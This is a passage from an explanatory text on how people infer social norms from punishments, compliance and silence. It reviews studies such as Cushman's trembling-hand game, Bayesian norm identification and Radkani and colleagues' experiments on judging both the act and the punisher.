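The test also matters for what onlookers can infer about the rule from a punishment. Suppose the town council fines the drummer. If onlookers think that waking the neighbour was a side effect, the fine shows them that the town forbids loud noise at midnight whatever the reason. If they think he played to wake her, the fine could reflect a rule only against tormenting neighbours. A punishment for a side effect is therefore better evidence of a strict rule than a punishment for the same harm done on purpose.

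### What punishing accidents teaches

These inferences are reliable only if the observer knows what punishers respond to, which includes outcomes as well as intentions. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, explains that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, but give much more weight to the outcome when they assign blame and punishment. One reason is that severe harm makes people suspect carelessness. People think a builder who drops a brick was unlucky if it misses everyone, but ask why he was not holding it properly if it injures someone.

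In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) designed a game in which a bad outcome could not be a sign of carelessness. Player 1 divided $10 between herself and Player 2 by rolling one of three dice. If she chose the selfish die, she kept all the money on a roll of 1 to 4, split it evenly on a 5 and gave it all away on a 6. Of the other two dice, one usually produced a fair split and the other a generous one, but any die could produce any of the three results. Player 2 decided in advance how to respond to each combination of die and result. He could raise or lower Player 1's earnings by up to $9, at no cost to himself.

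Player 2's response was $4.29 lower on average after a selfish result than after a fair one, but only $1.47 lower when Player 1 had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. Of the 30 people in that role, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice. The other five always gave the maximum reward.

Some of the effect of results came from a wish to even out the money. In a second condition, Player 1 had to roll a die that was equally likely to produce each result, so she had no control over the division. The response was still $2.17 lower after a selfish result than after a fair one. Subtracting this from the effect of results in the main game leaves about $2.12, the extra amount Player 2 deducted for a bad result when Player 1 had some influence over it. The deductions for intention, inequality and partial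 control add up to $5.76, almost exactly the amount by which selfish divisions lowered the response in a third condition, where Player 1 simply chose how to divide the money.

Cushman and colleagues suggest that people punish accidents to teach a lesson, which makes sense only if the offender can make the accident less likely next time. Nobody in the game could teach anything, because the players were anonymous and met only once, and the experimenters carried out only one in ten of the responses. The researchers think people may have brought the habit of punishing accidents from ordinary life, where they meet the same people again. This is possible, but the game did not test whether anyone learns from such punishment.

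The lesson would also be unclear. A player who chose the fair die and had bad luck could have done better only by choosing the generous die. If she treats the punishment as a message about her choice, as an action-signalling learner would, she will conclude that choosing the fair die was wrong, which is probably not what Player 2 thinks. She would interpret the punishment correctly only if she knew he was punishing the result.

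Someone who punishes an accident may not think badly of the offender. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a similar game in which some responders could punish and others could only choose whether to keep the same partner. The researchers expected punishment to depend on both intention and outcome, but partner choice to depend on intention alone, because intentions predict future behavior better than outcomes do. An onlooker might therefore learn more about what a punisher thinks of an offender from whether the two keep working together than from the punishment.

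Negligence falls between intention and bad luck, and Nobes (2023) points out that most studies comparing intention with outcome leave it out. In three studies reported in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, Sarin and Cushman found that people punished negligent agents even when no harm followed. People also punished these agents more than careful agents who caused harm, which reactions to bad outcomes cannot explain. For example, a driver who forgets to put the handbrake on can expect more punishment, even if the car stays where it is, than a careful driver whose brake fails and whose car hits a wall.

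Punishing people for forgetting is puzzling because nobody decides to forget. The driver did not weigh the risk of a fine against the trouble of pulling the handbrake, so a higher fine would not have deterred her. In *One thought too few* (2024), Sarin and Cushman suggest why punishing her might still be useful. They argue that negligence is at heart a failure of thought, and that people hold others responsible for failing to think of what would have helped them avoid a risk. If the fine makes the driver think of the handbrake whenever she parks on a hill, it has worked. It could do so because the memory of the fine is unpleasant or because she now understands that other people expect her to remember, so the proposal fits both the incentive account and the communicative account.

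However, according to *Varieties of Negligence* (2026), people evaluate a negligent person differently depending on what caused the failure of thought, such as a lack of diligence. To learn what standard of care a group expects, an onlooker would therefore have to find out why the driver forgot.

### A norm or a personal wish

Even when the offender's intention is clear, an objection to the act may reflect only one person's taste. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, give the example of a restaurant with a place to return trays. One customer, Bailey, leaves her tray on the table, and another, Casey, asks her to take it back. Casey may be asking because there is a norm of returning trays, or may just like tidy tables.

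In Tan and Ong's network, a single variable for the norm can influence both Bailey and Casey, while each has a separate desire. An objection from a second person is therefore stronger evidence of a norm than another objection from the same person. Suppose that 60% of customers would object to an abandoned tray if there were a norm against it, and 20% would object without one because they like tidiness. If the norm initially has a 50% probability, one customer's objection raises it to 75%, and a second customer's objection raises it to 90%. But if Casey either always objects or never does, hearing her object to another tray adds no evidence, because her first objection already showed that she would object every time, whether because of the norm or her own taste.

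Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about the tray and about a similar story in which someone drops paper in the street and a passer-by may object. They compared participants' conclusions with several versions of the network.

| What influences people's actions in the model | Correlation, trays | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|
| Desires and norms, where norms also shape desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
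| Desires and norms, each independent of the other | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desires, with norms acting only by shaping them | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires alone | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms alone | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong prefer the first model, but these correlations give it only weak support. For the trays, it did no better than a model without norms. Many participants were already certain that the norms existed, so the stories could do little to change their beliefs. Tan and Ong suggest testing people on norms from a more alien setting.

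Participants' other answers support the first model better. They thought people were more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm, so they did not treat desires as independent of norms. They also thought that, of two people who equally wanted to return a tray, the one subject to a norm was more likely to do so, which implies that a norm influences behaviour even when it does not change what people want.

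In both stories, participants became less confident that the norm existed after someone broke it, and more confident again after someone objected. Each episode of punishment therefore includes evidence against the norm as well as for it, because someone was willing to do what was punished.

### How far the rule extends

Suppose the new employee at the architects' office has now seen the manager give three rebukes, for emailing, texting and phoning a client. The office might have a narrow rule against contacting clients, or a broad rule against contacting anyone outside the firm, including builders and planning officials. If there are four ways to contact each group, the narrow rule covers four types of act and the broad rule covers 12. Both rules forbid all three acts that the manager rebuked.

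The size principle favours the narrow rule. If it is the true one, and each example is a random draw from the acts it forbids, the chance of drawing any particular type is 1/4. Under the broad rule it is 1/12. Three examples therefore favour the narrow rule by:

(1/4)³ ÷ (1/12)³ = 3³ = 27

If she considered the rules equally likely beforehand, the probability of the narrow rule is now 27/28, or about 96%. The three examples are also consistent with the broad rule, but if that were the rule, it would be a suspicious coincidence that they all involved clients.

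The calculation assumes that the examples are random draws from the violations of the true rule. A teacher who picks typical violations to illustrate a rule comes close to this, but a manager who reacts to whatever his staff do may not. If junior architects spend most of their time on clients' projects, three-quarters of their breaches of the broad rule might involve clients anyway. The ratio would then be only (1 ÷ 0.75)³, or about 2.4. If the employee sees acts that occur for reasons unconnected with the rule, and then sees whether the manager objects, three rebukes over clients favour neither rule, because he would object under either. To tell the two rules apart, she needs to see how he responds when someone phones a builder.

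Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), used the size principle to explain why people learn moral rules that forbid causing a harm but not failing to prevent it. They argue that a child could learn such distinctions from a small amount of evidence, whereas some philosophers attribute them to emotion or an innate moral grammar. A utilitarian rule, which tells people to minimise harm however it arises, covers both causing harm and allowing it. If every example a child sees is of someone causing harm, the narrower rule against causing harm explains the examples better.

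*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of rule violations where someone's action caused an outcome. Participants applied the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. However, Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that participants drew this conclusion from a single example. The size principle is weak after one example, since a rule half as broad gains an advantage of only two to one. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people, who have mostly learned rules about what people do rather than what they allow, also use this experience and expect the next rule to be similar. This expectation is a prior, and it could equally well be innate, as nativists say.

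A later experiment measured the size principle more directly, by having participants judge whom a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island shared by two groups of invented creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the words "This is against the rule", and then judged whether the rule also covered the other group and a visitor. If the rule covered everyone, seeing four violators from the first group would be more surprising the smaller that group was.

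| Sampled group's share of the island | Odds for a narrow rule, by the size principle | How often participants chose a narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 19% |

Narrow readings became less common as the group grew, as the size principle implies, but only slightly, even though the odds in favour of a narrow rule fell by a factor of more than 250 between a 20% group and an 80% group. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may be biased towards rules that include everyone. Such a bias would explain why narrow readings were rarer than expected when the group was small, but not why they were nearly as common when it was large. A more likely reason for the small change is that participants doubted that the four violators were a random sample, since the violators had been picked out one after another in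 a video.

The researchers also tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight were sensitive to the size of the group, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everybody. So people use the size principle, but only weakly, and a punisher who wants to convey a narrow rule should not rely on three examples.

### Learning from people who obey

A newcomer who attended only to punishments would learn very little in a town where everyone behaves well. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), designed a learner that uses compliance, violations and sanctions together. For each possible norm *n*, it keeps the odds that *n* exists compared with there being no norms at all, and updates them after each observation:

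new odds = old odds × P(observation | n) ÷ P(observation | no norms)

Working with odds lets the learner consider overlapping norms separately. If only two roads lead to a village, for instance, a ban on one is the same as a duty to take the other, so the learner can't treat the two norms as rival hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose visitors to a park can reach the café across the lawn, along the drive or round the lake, and all three routes are equally convenient. A newcomer suspects a norm against walking on the lawn. The learner assumes that, if there is a norm, people decide to obey it with probability p_comp and then choose at random among the permitted routes. Otherwise they choose among all the routes:

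P(route | n) = p_comp × P(route | permitted routes) + (1 − p_comp) × P(route | all routes)

With p_comp at 0.99, seeing one visitor take the drive multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.5, since the norm would raise the chance of that choice from one in three to about one in two. Seeing ten visitors all avoid the lawn multiplies the odds by more than 50, so the newcomer becomes fairly sure of the norm without seeing anyone punished. If the lawn is muddy, their choices are much weaker evidence, because people would avoid it anyway. The learner therefore has to know what people would do without the norm, which inverse planning also requires.

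Three more probabilities describe sanctions. An enforcer sees a violation with probability p_obs and, if he sees it, sanctions it with probability p_sanc. Someone may also punish a person for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as malice, with a small probability p_pun.

| | Someone reacts | Nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| The act breaks the norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) |
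| The act does not break it | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

In their simulations, Cranefield and colleagues set p_obs and p_sanc at 0.99 and p_pun at 0.01. When someone walks on the lawn, the odds that a norm forbids it fall to a hundredth of their former value, because almost nobody would cross the lawn if there were such a norm. If the park keeper then blows his whistle, the odds go up by a factor of 98, which leaves them about where they started. If people obey only 70% of the time, the walk cuts the odds to 0.3 of their former value, and the walk and the whistle together multiply them by about 29, so punishments are most informative where people often misbehave.

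The simulations fit this pattern. A learner watched agents travel through a random network of 35 locations governed by up to seven norms. Precision was the percentage of the learner's own plans that complied with the true norms, and recall was the percentage of compliant plans that it was willing to use. Sanctions made little difference when violations were rare. They improved precision when 30% of behaviour broke the norms, though the learner also ruled out some permitted plans.

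After 20 observations with a 1% violation rate, the Bayesian learner had a precision of 65% and a recall of 96%. An earlier method that learned only from sanctions scored 45% and 5%, and one that assumed general compliance scored zero on both. With a 30% violation rate, the Bayesian learner scored 67% and 85%, and neither of the other methods exceeded 5% on either measure. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote the norms in the form their own learner used. The Bayesian learner's precision is less impressive than its recall, since about a third of its plans still broke a norm even though it usually avoided violating the 18 most likely candidate norms.

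### Learning norms without any punishment

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) removed sanctions altogether. In a Markov game, several agents act at each step, and their combined actions determine what happens next and what reward each agent gets. In the paper's game, agents gathered apples that grew back more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Some agents cleaned the river, and others farmed.

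A norm in the game is a function ν that equals 1 when an agent's behaviour breaks it and 0 otherwise. One norm forbade taking apples from another agent's territory. Another required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. An agent's overall reward is its ordinary reward *R* minus a cost for each norm it thinks it may be breaking:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν

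Here P(ν) is how probable the agent considers the norm, and C(ν) is how much the agent dislikes breaking it. This dislike does not depend on whether anyone is watching, so these agents resemble people who have internalised a norm.

The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and acts on them. After seeing the others' actions *a* in situation *s*, it updates its belief in each norm:

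new P(ν) ∝ P(a | s, ν) × old P(ν), where P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

Q^ν(s, a) is how well action *a* serves an agent that follows the norm. The learner is again doing inverse planning, but it already knows what the agents want and is looking for a shared rule.

The learner considered 68 possible norms while three experienced agents followed five of them. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the true norms on average, whereas methods that learn by trial and error from sanctions need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it inferred were real, or roughly four true norms and nine false ones. When only one norm was in force, 6% of the norms it inferred were real.

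Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% polluted, so the agents never moved about when it was that dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. The learner also gave a true norm, that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples, a final probability of only 0.4. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase the cleaners across the map, and the learner took these failures as evidence against the norm.

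Sanctions would help with the second mistake but not the first. If the cleaners had complained whenever a farmer failed to pay, the learner could have seen that the duty existed and was just hard to fulfil. But nobody can complain about an act that never happens, so the learner would have had to move about beside a filthy river, or see someone else do it without objection, to discover that it was free to do so.

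Some norms also survived when Oldenburg and Tan gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one with a novice. A ban on picking too many apples lasted even when each agent lived only 50 steps. Duties that applied to a single role did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps, because a novice might have only one agent to learn from. In another simulation, three novices watched one another, tried out possible norms and converged on a shared set, many of which served no purpose. Learners can evidently create norms this way when they assume that others know the rules and copy their guesses.

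### What silence reveals

When someone crosses the lawn and nobody objects, Cranefield and colleagues' formulas multiply the odds of the norm by 1 − p_obs × p_sanc, on top of the effect of the walk itself. The value of silence as evidence therefore depends on how often violations draw a sanction. With the same 1% chance of unrelated punishment, the effects are:

| Chance that a violation draws a sanction | Effect of a sanction on the odds | Effect of silence on the odds |
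|---|---|---|
| 98% | × 98 | × 0.02 |
| 50% | × 51 | × 0.5 |
| 15% | × 16 | × 0.85 |
| 2% | × 3 | × 0.98 |

Inconsistent enforcement weakens silence as evidence of what the rule is much more than it weakens sanctions. If 15% of violations draw a whistle, it takes about 17 unpunished cases to cancel the evidence from one whistle. If 98% of violations draw a whistle, two unpunished cases are more than enough.

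A newcomer rarely knows the rate of enforcement, but she can estimate it from rules she already knows. Suppose a sign in the park says that dogs must be on leads. The keeper's silence about the lawn is strong evidence that no rule covers it if he stops every loose dog, but weak evidence if he ignores them. She can also check whether he was looking. Suppose he sees 30% of violations and whistles at half of those. His silence then multiplies the odds that there is a rule by 0.85 if she doesn't know whether he was watching, but by 0.5 if she saw him watching.

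The formulas leave out why the person crossed the lawn. A keeper who enforces the norm strictly might still let a small child run across after a ball. Similarly, the owner of an umbrella might say nothing to a man who brings it straight back with an apology. Silence in such cases shows that the enforcer excuses accidents or small children, and the norm may be just as strict for everyone else. A learner that records only the route and the absence of a whistle would count the child's run as evidence against the norm.

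## Judging the act and the punisher at the same time

A newcomer to the park can estimate how strictly the keeper enforces its rules because she can read some of them on signs. People who watch a punishment often can't check the punisher against known rules in this way. After the student protests of spring 2024, some university leaders dispersed and suspended the protesters. As Radkani and colleagues observe, some onlookers thought this was proportionate and concluded that the protests had broken norms of safe and respectful conduct. Others thought it was harsh and concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' cause. People were divided in the same way over leaders who did nothing. Onlookers needed to know how fair the leaders were to judge what the suspensions showed about the protests, but the suspensions were also part of their evidence about the leaders' fairness.

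### Three observers of one punishment

Suppose there are two kinds of punisher. A just one punishes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones, and an indiscriminate one punishes half of each. People much like the second kind exist. *Justification and Legitimate Punishment* (Xiao and Tan, 2014) describes a game in which a third party saw whether one player had lied to another and could then punish the first player. When third parties could profit from punishing, most punished whether or not the player had lied.

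Nina sees someone punished for an unfamiliar act. She thinks the act is as likely to be wrong as not, and she is 90% sure the punisher is just. To apply Bayes' rule to the four possibilities, she multiplies the prior of each by the chance that it would have led to a punishment.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of punishment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act, just punisher | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
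| Harmless act, just punisher | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Wrong act, indiscriminate punisher | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Harmless act, indiscriminate punisher | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The four products add up to 0.5. The two for possibilities in which the act is wrong add up to 0.43, so the probability that the act is wrong rises to 0.43 ÷ 0.5 = 0.86. The two for possibilities in which the punisher is just add up to 0.45, so the probability that the punisher is just stays at 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.90.

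Omar and Ruth see the same punishment. Neither has any idea whether the punisher is just, but Omar is fairly sure the punished act is harmless and Ruth is fairly sure it is wrong.

| Observer | Probability that the act is wrong | Probability that the punisher is just |
|---|---|---|
| Nina | 0.5 → 0.86 | 0.9 → 0.90 |
| Omar | 0.1 → 0.21 | 0.5 → 0.26 |
| Ruth | 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.5 → 0.62 |

Nina learned about the act, while Omar and Ruth learned mainly about the punisher and came to opposite conclusions. Omar thought a just punisher had an 18% chance of punishing this act and an indiscriminate one had a 50% chance, so the punishment made him suspect that the punisher was indiscriminate. If he had been certain that the punisher was just, the same punishment would have raised his probability that the act was wrong from 0.1 to 0.5. Because he wasn't certain, he could also explain the punishment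 as indiscriminate.

If the act had gone unpunished, Omar would have thought better of the punisher, but Ruth's probability that the punisher was just would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.26.

### What the punisher weighs

Real punishers also choose how severe to be, and they can have favourites or something to gain. In the full model by Radkani and colleagues, observers assume that a punisher considering a response *p* weighs what it would do to the target, how well it would fit the wrong, and what it would cost or bring the punisher:

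U_total(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α₁ × α_self × U_self(p)

Each U is a consequence of the response, and the α beside it is how much the punisher cares about that consequence. U_target is zero if the punisher does nothing and becomes more negative as the punishment gets heavier. The punisher's bias, α_target, runs from −0.5, for someone who wants the target to suffer, to 0.5, for someone who wants to protect the target. U_self is positive if the punisher gains from punishing and negative if the punisher loses by it. The justice motive, α_justice, and selfishness, α_self, each run from 0 to 1. The constants α₀ and α₁ put the three terms on a common scale.

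The middle term depends on how harsh the response is for the act in question:

harshness(p) = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target(p) + h₀

U_justice(p) = harshness(p) if harshness(p) ≤ 0, and −γ × harshness(p) if harshness(p) > 0

Harshness is zero when the response fits the act, negative when it is too lenient, and positive when it is too severe. U_justice is therefore highest for a fitting response and falls as the response becomes more lenient or more severe, with γ setting how fast it falls on the severe side. Because U_target is negative, a heavier punishment raises harshness, and η_w must be negative for a worse act to lower harshness. The researchers estimated η_w and η_t from participants' ratings of how harsh various punishments were.

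The punisher usually picks the response with the highest total utility, but not always. A softmax rule expresses this:

P(p | wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self) ∝ exp(β × U_total(p))

The larger β is, the more reliably the punisher chooses the best option. The observer then applies inverse planning to the punisher's choice:

P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self) × P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self)

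This is Nina's calculation with four unknowns instead of two. It describes how observers imagine punishers decide, so it could be right about observers even if real punishers decide differently.

Some made-up numbers show how the terms interact. Let the target's loss be 0, 0.5 or 1 for no punishment, a mild one or a harsh one, and let wrongness be 0, 0.5 or 1. Set η_w to −1, h₀ to 0, β to 4 and the other constants to 1, and suppose that the punisher has nothing to gain or lose. The chance of a harsh punishment is then:

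| Punisher | Harmless act | Somewhat wrong act | Very wrong act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and impartial | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Just, but fond of the target | 0.2% | 4% | 67% |
| Just, but hostile to the target | 9% | 26% | 95% |
| Hostile, with no justice motive | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Harsh punishment by the last of these punishers is no evidence about the act. Harsh punishment by the just and impartial one favours "very wrong" over "harmless" by about 55 to 1. The odds rise to about 280 to 1 if a just punisher is fond of the target and fall to about 11 to 1 if he is hostile. For example, a father who sends his own daughter off the pitch gives spectators better evidence of a foul than if he sent off a girl he dislikes.

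### Paji, Tudo and the jats

To test the model, the researchers had to control what people believed before they saw a punishment, so they invented six societies. In one, an authority called Paji catches someone called Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. In other stories, the target loses a privilege or has to do an unpleasant task. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was. They gave these ratings before learning the authority's response, and again for each of the three possible responses.

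In study 1, 358 participants read stories that gave information about the authority's concern for justice, about the act, or about neither. When participants knew only that the authority cared about justice, they rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. The difference was about 0.7 points when the authority did not particularly care about justice, and about 0.3 when the story had already described the act as common and harmless. If the authority cared about justice, a harsh punishment also made the act seem 0.6 points worse than a mild one did.

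Participants who already had a firm view of the act learned about the authority instead. When the act was clearly wrong, an authority who punished it seemed 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing. When it was somewhat wrong, the difference was about one point, and authorities who punished harshly seemed no more concerned with justice than those who punished mildly. When it was harmless, punishing made the authority seem about 1.5 points less concerned with justice. Participants also thought that authorities who punished harmless acts were biased against the target, and that those who ignored wrong acts were biased in the target's favour.

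Radkani and colleagues had found much the same in 2023 with 100 participants, five stories and a model that left out what the punisher might personally lose. Participants' views of the authority changed most when it failed to punish a very harmful act. Participants who were told that the authority was not motivated by justice were much more likely to say they did not know how wrong the act was. Those who were told nothing about the authority leaned towards assuming that it cared about justice, so people may start out with some trust in a punisher they know nothing about.

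In Study 2, which had 535 participants, the authority was the target's ally, competitor or neither. As in the table of made-up numbers, participants learned more about the act when the authority's choice was unexpected (an ally punished it or a competitor left it unpunished) than when it was expected. This effect was clear when participants knew nothing else about the authority. It was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, when they already knew that the authority cared about justice. Participants also learned more about an ally's concern for justice than about a competitor's.

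The 361 participants in study 3 read about authorities who stood to gain from punishing, to lose from it, or neither. They judged authorities who chose against their own interests to be less selfish and somewhat more concerned with justice. But participants did not always believe the gains and losses described in the stories, and some of the predicted effects appeared only when the researchers used participants' own estimates of what the authority stood to gain or lose.

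### How good the model is

A model with this many parameters can fit a set of answers without explaining them, so in study 1 the researchers fitted it to five of the stories and predicted how beliefs would change in the sixth, repeating this for each story. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.93 for wrongness, 0.76 for the justice motive, 0.96 for bias and 0.32 for selfishness. The correlation for selfishness is low partly because the authorities in study 1 had nothing to gain or lose, so there was little change to predict.

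They then used the parameters from study 1 to predict studies 2 and 3, and compared the model with regressions. Some regressions used only how much the punishment hurt the target, and others also used what the authority lost or gained by punishing. The regressions represent earlier theories in which people simply associate heavy punishment with a serious offence, or a punisher's personal loss with good character. Each of the four beliefs had its own regression, whereas the full model had to predict all of them with one set of parameters.

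| Change in belief about | Full model | Harm to the target | Harm to the target, and cost or gain to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Justice motive | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the full model also used participants' initial beliefs. In study 1, the researchers gave each regression the initial belief about whatever it was predicting, and the full model still did better. But a simple regression that adds up its inputs can't represent how people like Omar interpret a punishment in light of their other beliefs. The results are strong evidence that beliefs about the act and the punisher depend on each other, but weaker evidence that people combine them by anything like Bayes' rule, since a regression that allowed the inputs to interact would have been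 harder to beat. The correlations also describe averages over many participants, and an average can look Bayesian even if few individuals do.

The model also failed to predict that participants would see authorities who responded unjustly as more selfish, even when the authorities gained nothing by it, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In the model, selfishness matters only through what the punisher stands to gain or lose, so someone who punishes a harmless act for no profit gives little sign of being selfish. People seem to use the word more broadly, for anyone who doesn't treat others fairly. Radkani and colleagues suggest linking selfishness and unfairness directly in future models. The model also failed to predict that authorities would generally seem more just when they acted against their own interests.

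All of these participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, reading about fictional places. As with blicking, people probably rely more on the punisher when they judge daxing than they would for a familiar act. The researchers measured what people said they believed, and nobody had a chance to dax, so the studies don't show whether those who learned that it was wrong would have avoided it.

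### Why seeing the same punishments may not bring people together

Study 4 tested whether people who start out disagreeing come to agree if they see enough punishments. It used three groups of 52 to 57 people. One group believed daxing was wrong, another believed it was harmless, and the third had no opinion about daxing but believed the authority was just. All three groups then read that the authority had harshly punished daxing on four consecutive days.

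| Groups compared | Gap on wrongness after four punishments | Gap on the authority's justice |
|---|---|---|
| "Daxing is wrong" and "the authority is just" | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| "Daxing is wrong" and "daxing is harmless" | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The first pair of groups had come to agree that daxing was wrong and that the authority was just. Because the groups were small, the true gaps between them could have been as large as 0.6 or 0.7 points, but they were clearly much smaller than the gaps between the second pair. The second pair still disagreed about daxing and now also disagreed about the authority, whom neither group had known anything about at the start.

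Neither group in the second pair need have reasoned badly, because Bayes' rule guarantees agreement between people who see the same evidence only if they also started with the same beliefs. Ruth and Omar represent the two groups. After four punishments by someone who is either just or indiscriminate, Ruth assigns a probability of 0.99 to the act being wrong and 0.90 to the punisher being just, while Omar assigns 0.56 and 0.51. They began with the same opinion of the punisher and now disagree, although neither has made an error.

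Omar and Ruth would still agree eventually, because an indiscriminate punisher who punishes only half the time is unlikely to punish eight times in a row. After eight punishments, Omar would be more than 90% sure that the act was wrong. But suppose the alternative to a just punisher is a hostile one, who punishes 90% of acts whether or not they are wrong, as the manager's critics believe he does with newcomers. After four punishments, Omar puts the probability that the act was wrong at 0.18 and the probability that the punisher is just at 0.09, while Ruth puts them at 0.95 and 0.47. A thousand more punishments would hardly change these figures, because a just punisher treats a wrong act exactly as a hostile one treats a harmless act. To persuade Omar that the punishments are fair, the punisher would have to let someone off for an act that Omar knows to be harmless.

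People already differ in these ways in ordinary life. In study 1, the researchers measured participants' right-wing authoritarianism, which includes deference to authority and the wish to punish people who break norms. Participants who scored higher began with a higher opinion of the authorities and a lower opinion of the acts. These differences persisted after the authority harshly punished a somewhat wrong act. When the researchers simulated four more punishments, the differences either persisted or grew.

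Radkani and colleagues suspect that punishers and their targets often start from different beliefs too. An authority is usually confident of its own good motives, whereas the target may be more confident that the act was harmless. If the authority punishes severely to show how serious the act was, the target may conclude that the authority is biased. Leniency can be misread in a similar way. A head teacher who lets a boy off lightly for bullying because his parents are divorcing may seem to the other parents not to care about bullying.

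Punishment did not persuade people that an act was right in any of the four studies. Some real punishments may come closer. A 2005 study by Depoorter and Vanneste, which the same researchers cite, asked young adults about sanctions for sharing music files. When the sanctions were more severe, those who had never shared files thought sharing was less ethical, but those who had shared files thought it was more ethical. A Bayesian observer could react as the file-sharers did if she believed the authority could gain by suppressing good conduct. If she thinks it punishes 90% of good acts and 10% of bad ones, a punishment lowers her probability that an act was wrong from 0.5 to 0.1. The file-sharers might have thought this about record companies, or they might have resented the threat.

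### Punishers who stand to gain

Economists have tested whether a punisher's motives affect what people do as well as what they say. In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) analysed the choices of 883 people in Britain who played a game in groups of three. One player, the decider, chose between a project that paid everyone £8 and another that paid the decider and one partner £12 each but the third player only £6. Before this choice, another player, the punisher, could announce a fee of £2 for each of the two who gained from the unequal project. Even with the fee, the decider would earn £10 from the unequal project, £2 more than from the equal one.

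In one version, the punisher was the player left out of the unequal project, so the fee could protect the punisher's own earnings. In the other, the punisher was the decider's partner, so the fee could help only the third player and might cost the punisher £2. The decider's payoffs were the same in both versions. Each decider said what they would do with and without the fee.

| Deciders who | Fee could protect the punisher | Fee could protect someone else |
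|---|---|---|
| Chose the equal project without a fee | 47% | 39% |
| Chose the equal project with a fee | 48% | 55% |
| Chose it only if there was a fee | 14% | 21% |
| Chose it only if there was no fee | 13% | 4% |

The fee made deciders more willing to share, but only when it protected someone other than the punisher. When it could protect the punisher, it led nearly as many people to stop sharing as to start. Incentives alone can't explain this difference, because the fee reduced the benefit of the unequal project from £4 to £2 in both versions.

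The researchers also asked participants who had not yet learned their role how appropriate each project was. On a five-point scale, people rated the equal project 1.75 points above the unequal one when there was no fee. When the punisher imposed a fee for personal benefit, the difference fell to 0.73 points. When the fee was for someone else's benefit, the difference hardly changed, but participants expected other people to disapprove of the unequal project more strongly and expected many more deciders to share.

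The model of joint inference explains part of this result. If a punisher profits from a fee, greed is enough to explain why he imposed it, so the fee is weak evidence that the act is wrong. But weak evidence should barely change people's opinions, and here their disapproval fell by more than half. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that choosing the unequal project may seem like fair retaliation against a selfish punisher. If so, participants were now judging whether it was acceptable to stand up to someone who had tried to bully the decider, rather than whether it was acceptable to take money at a stranger's expense, and they had not learned that selfishness was more acceptable than they had thought.

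Two features of the game complicate the comparison. A punisher who could have imposed a fee to protect his own earnings but chose not to might seem trusting. Deciders may have rewarded this, which would help explain why more of them shared without a fee in that version. The unselfish punishers also risked their own money, so their fees may have been convincing because they were costly, not because they helped someone else. *The motive matters* (2024), the published version of the study, found that the normative message was somewhat weaker when punishing cost the punisher less, so cost seems to contribute to the message.

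The person punished is also more likely to resist if the punisher seems to have bad motives. *Towards a more inclusive and effective paradigm for achieving criminal justice*, from the European Commission's research service CORDIS, describes experiments in which wrongdoers became hostile and less willing to change if they thought their punisher was selfish or spiteful. In *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis varied whether people could attribute ulterior motives to those who punished them. As the title indicates, suspecting such motives led people to punish the punisher in return.

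### Punishing acts that people approve of

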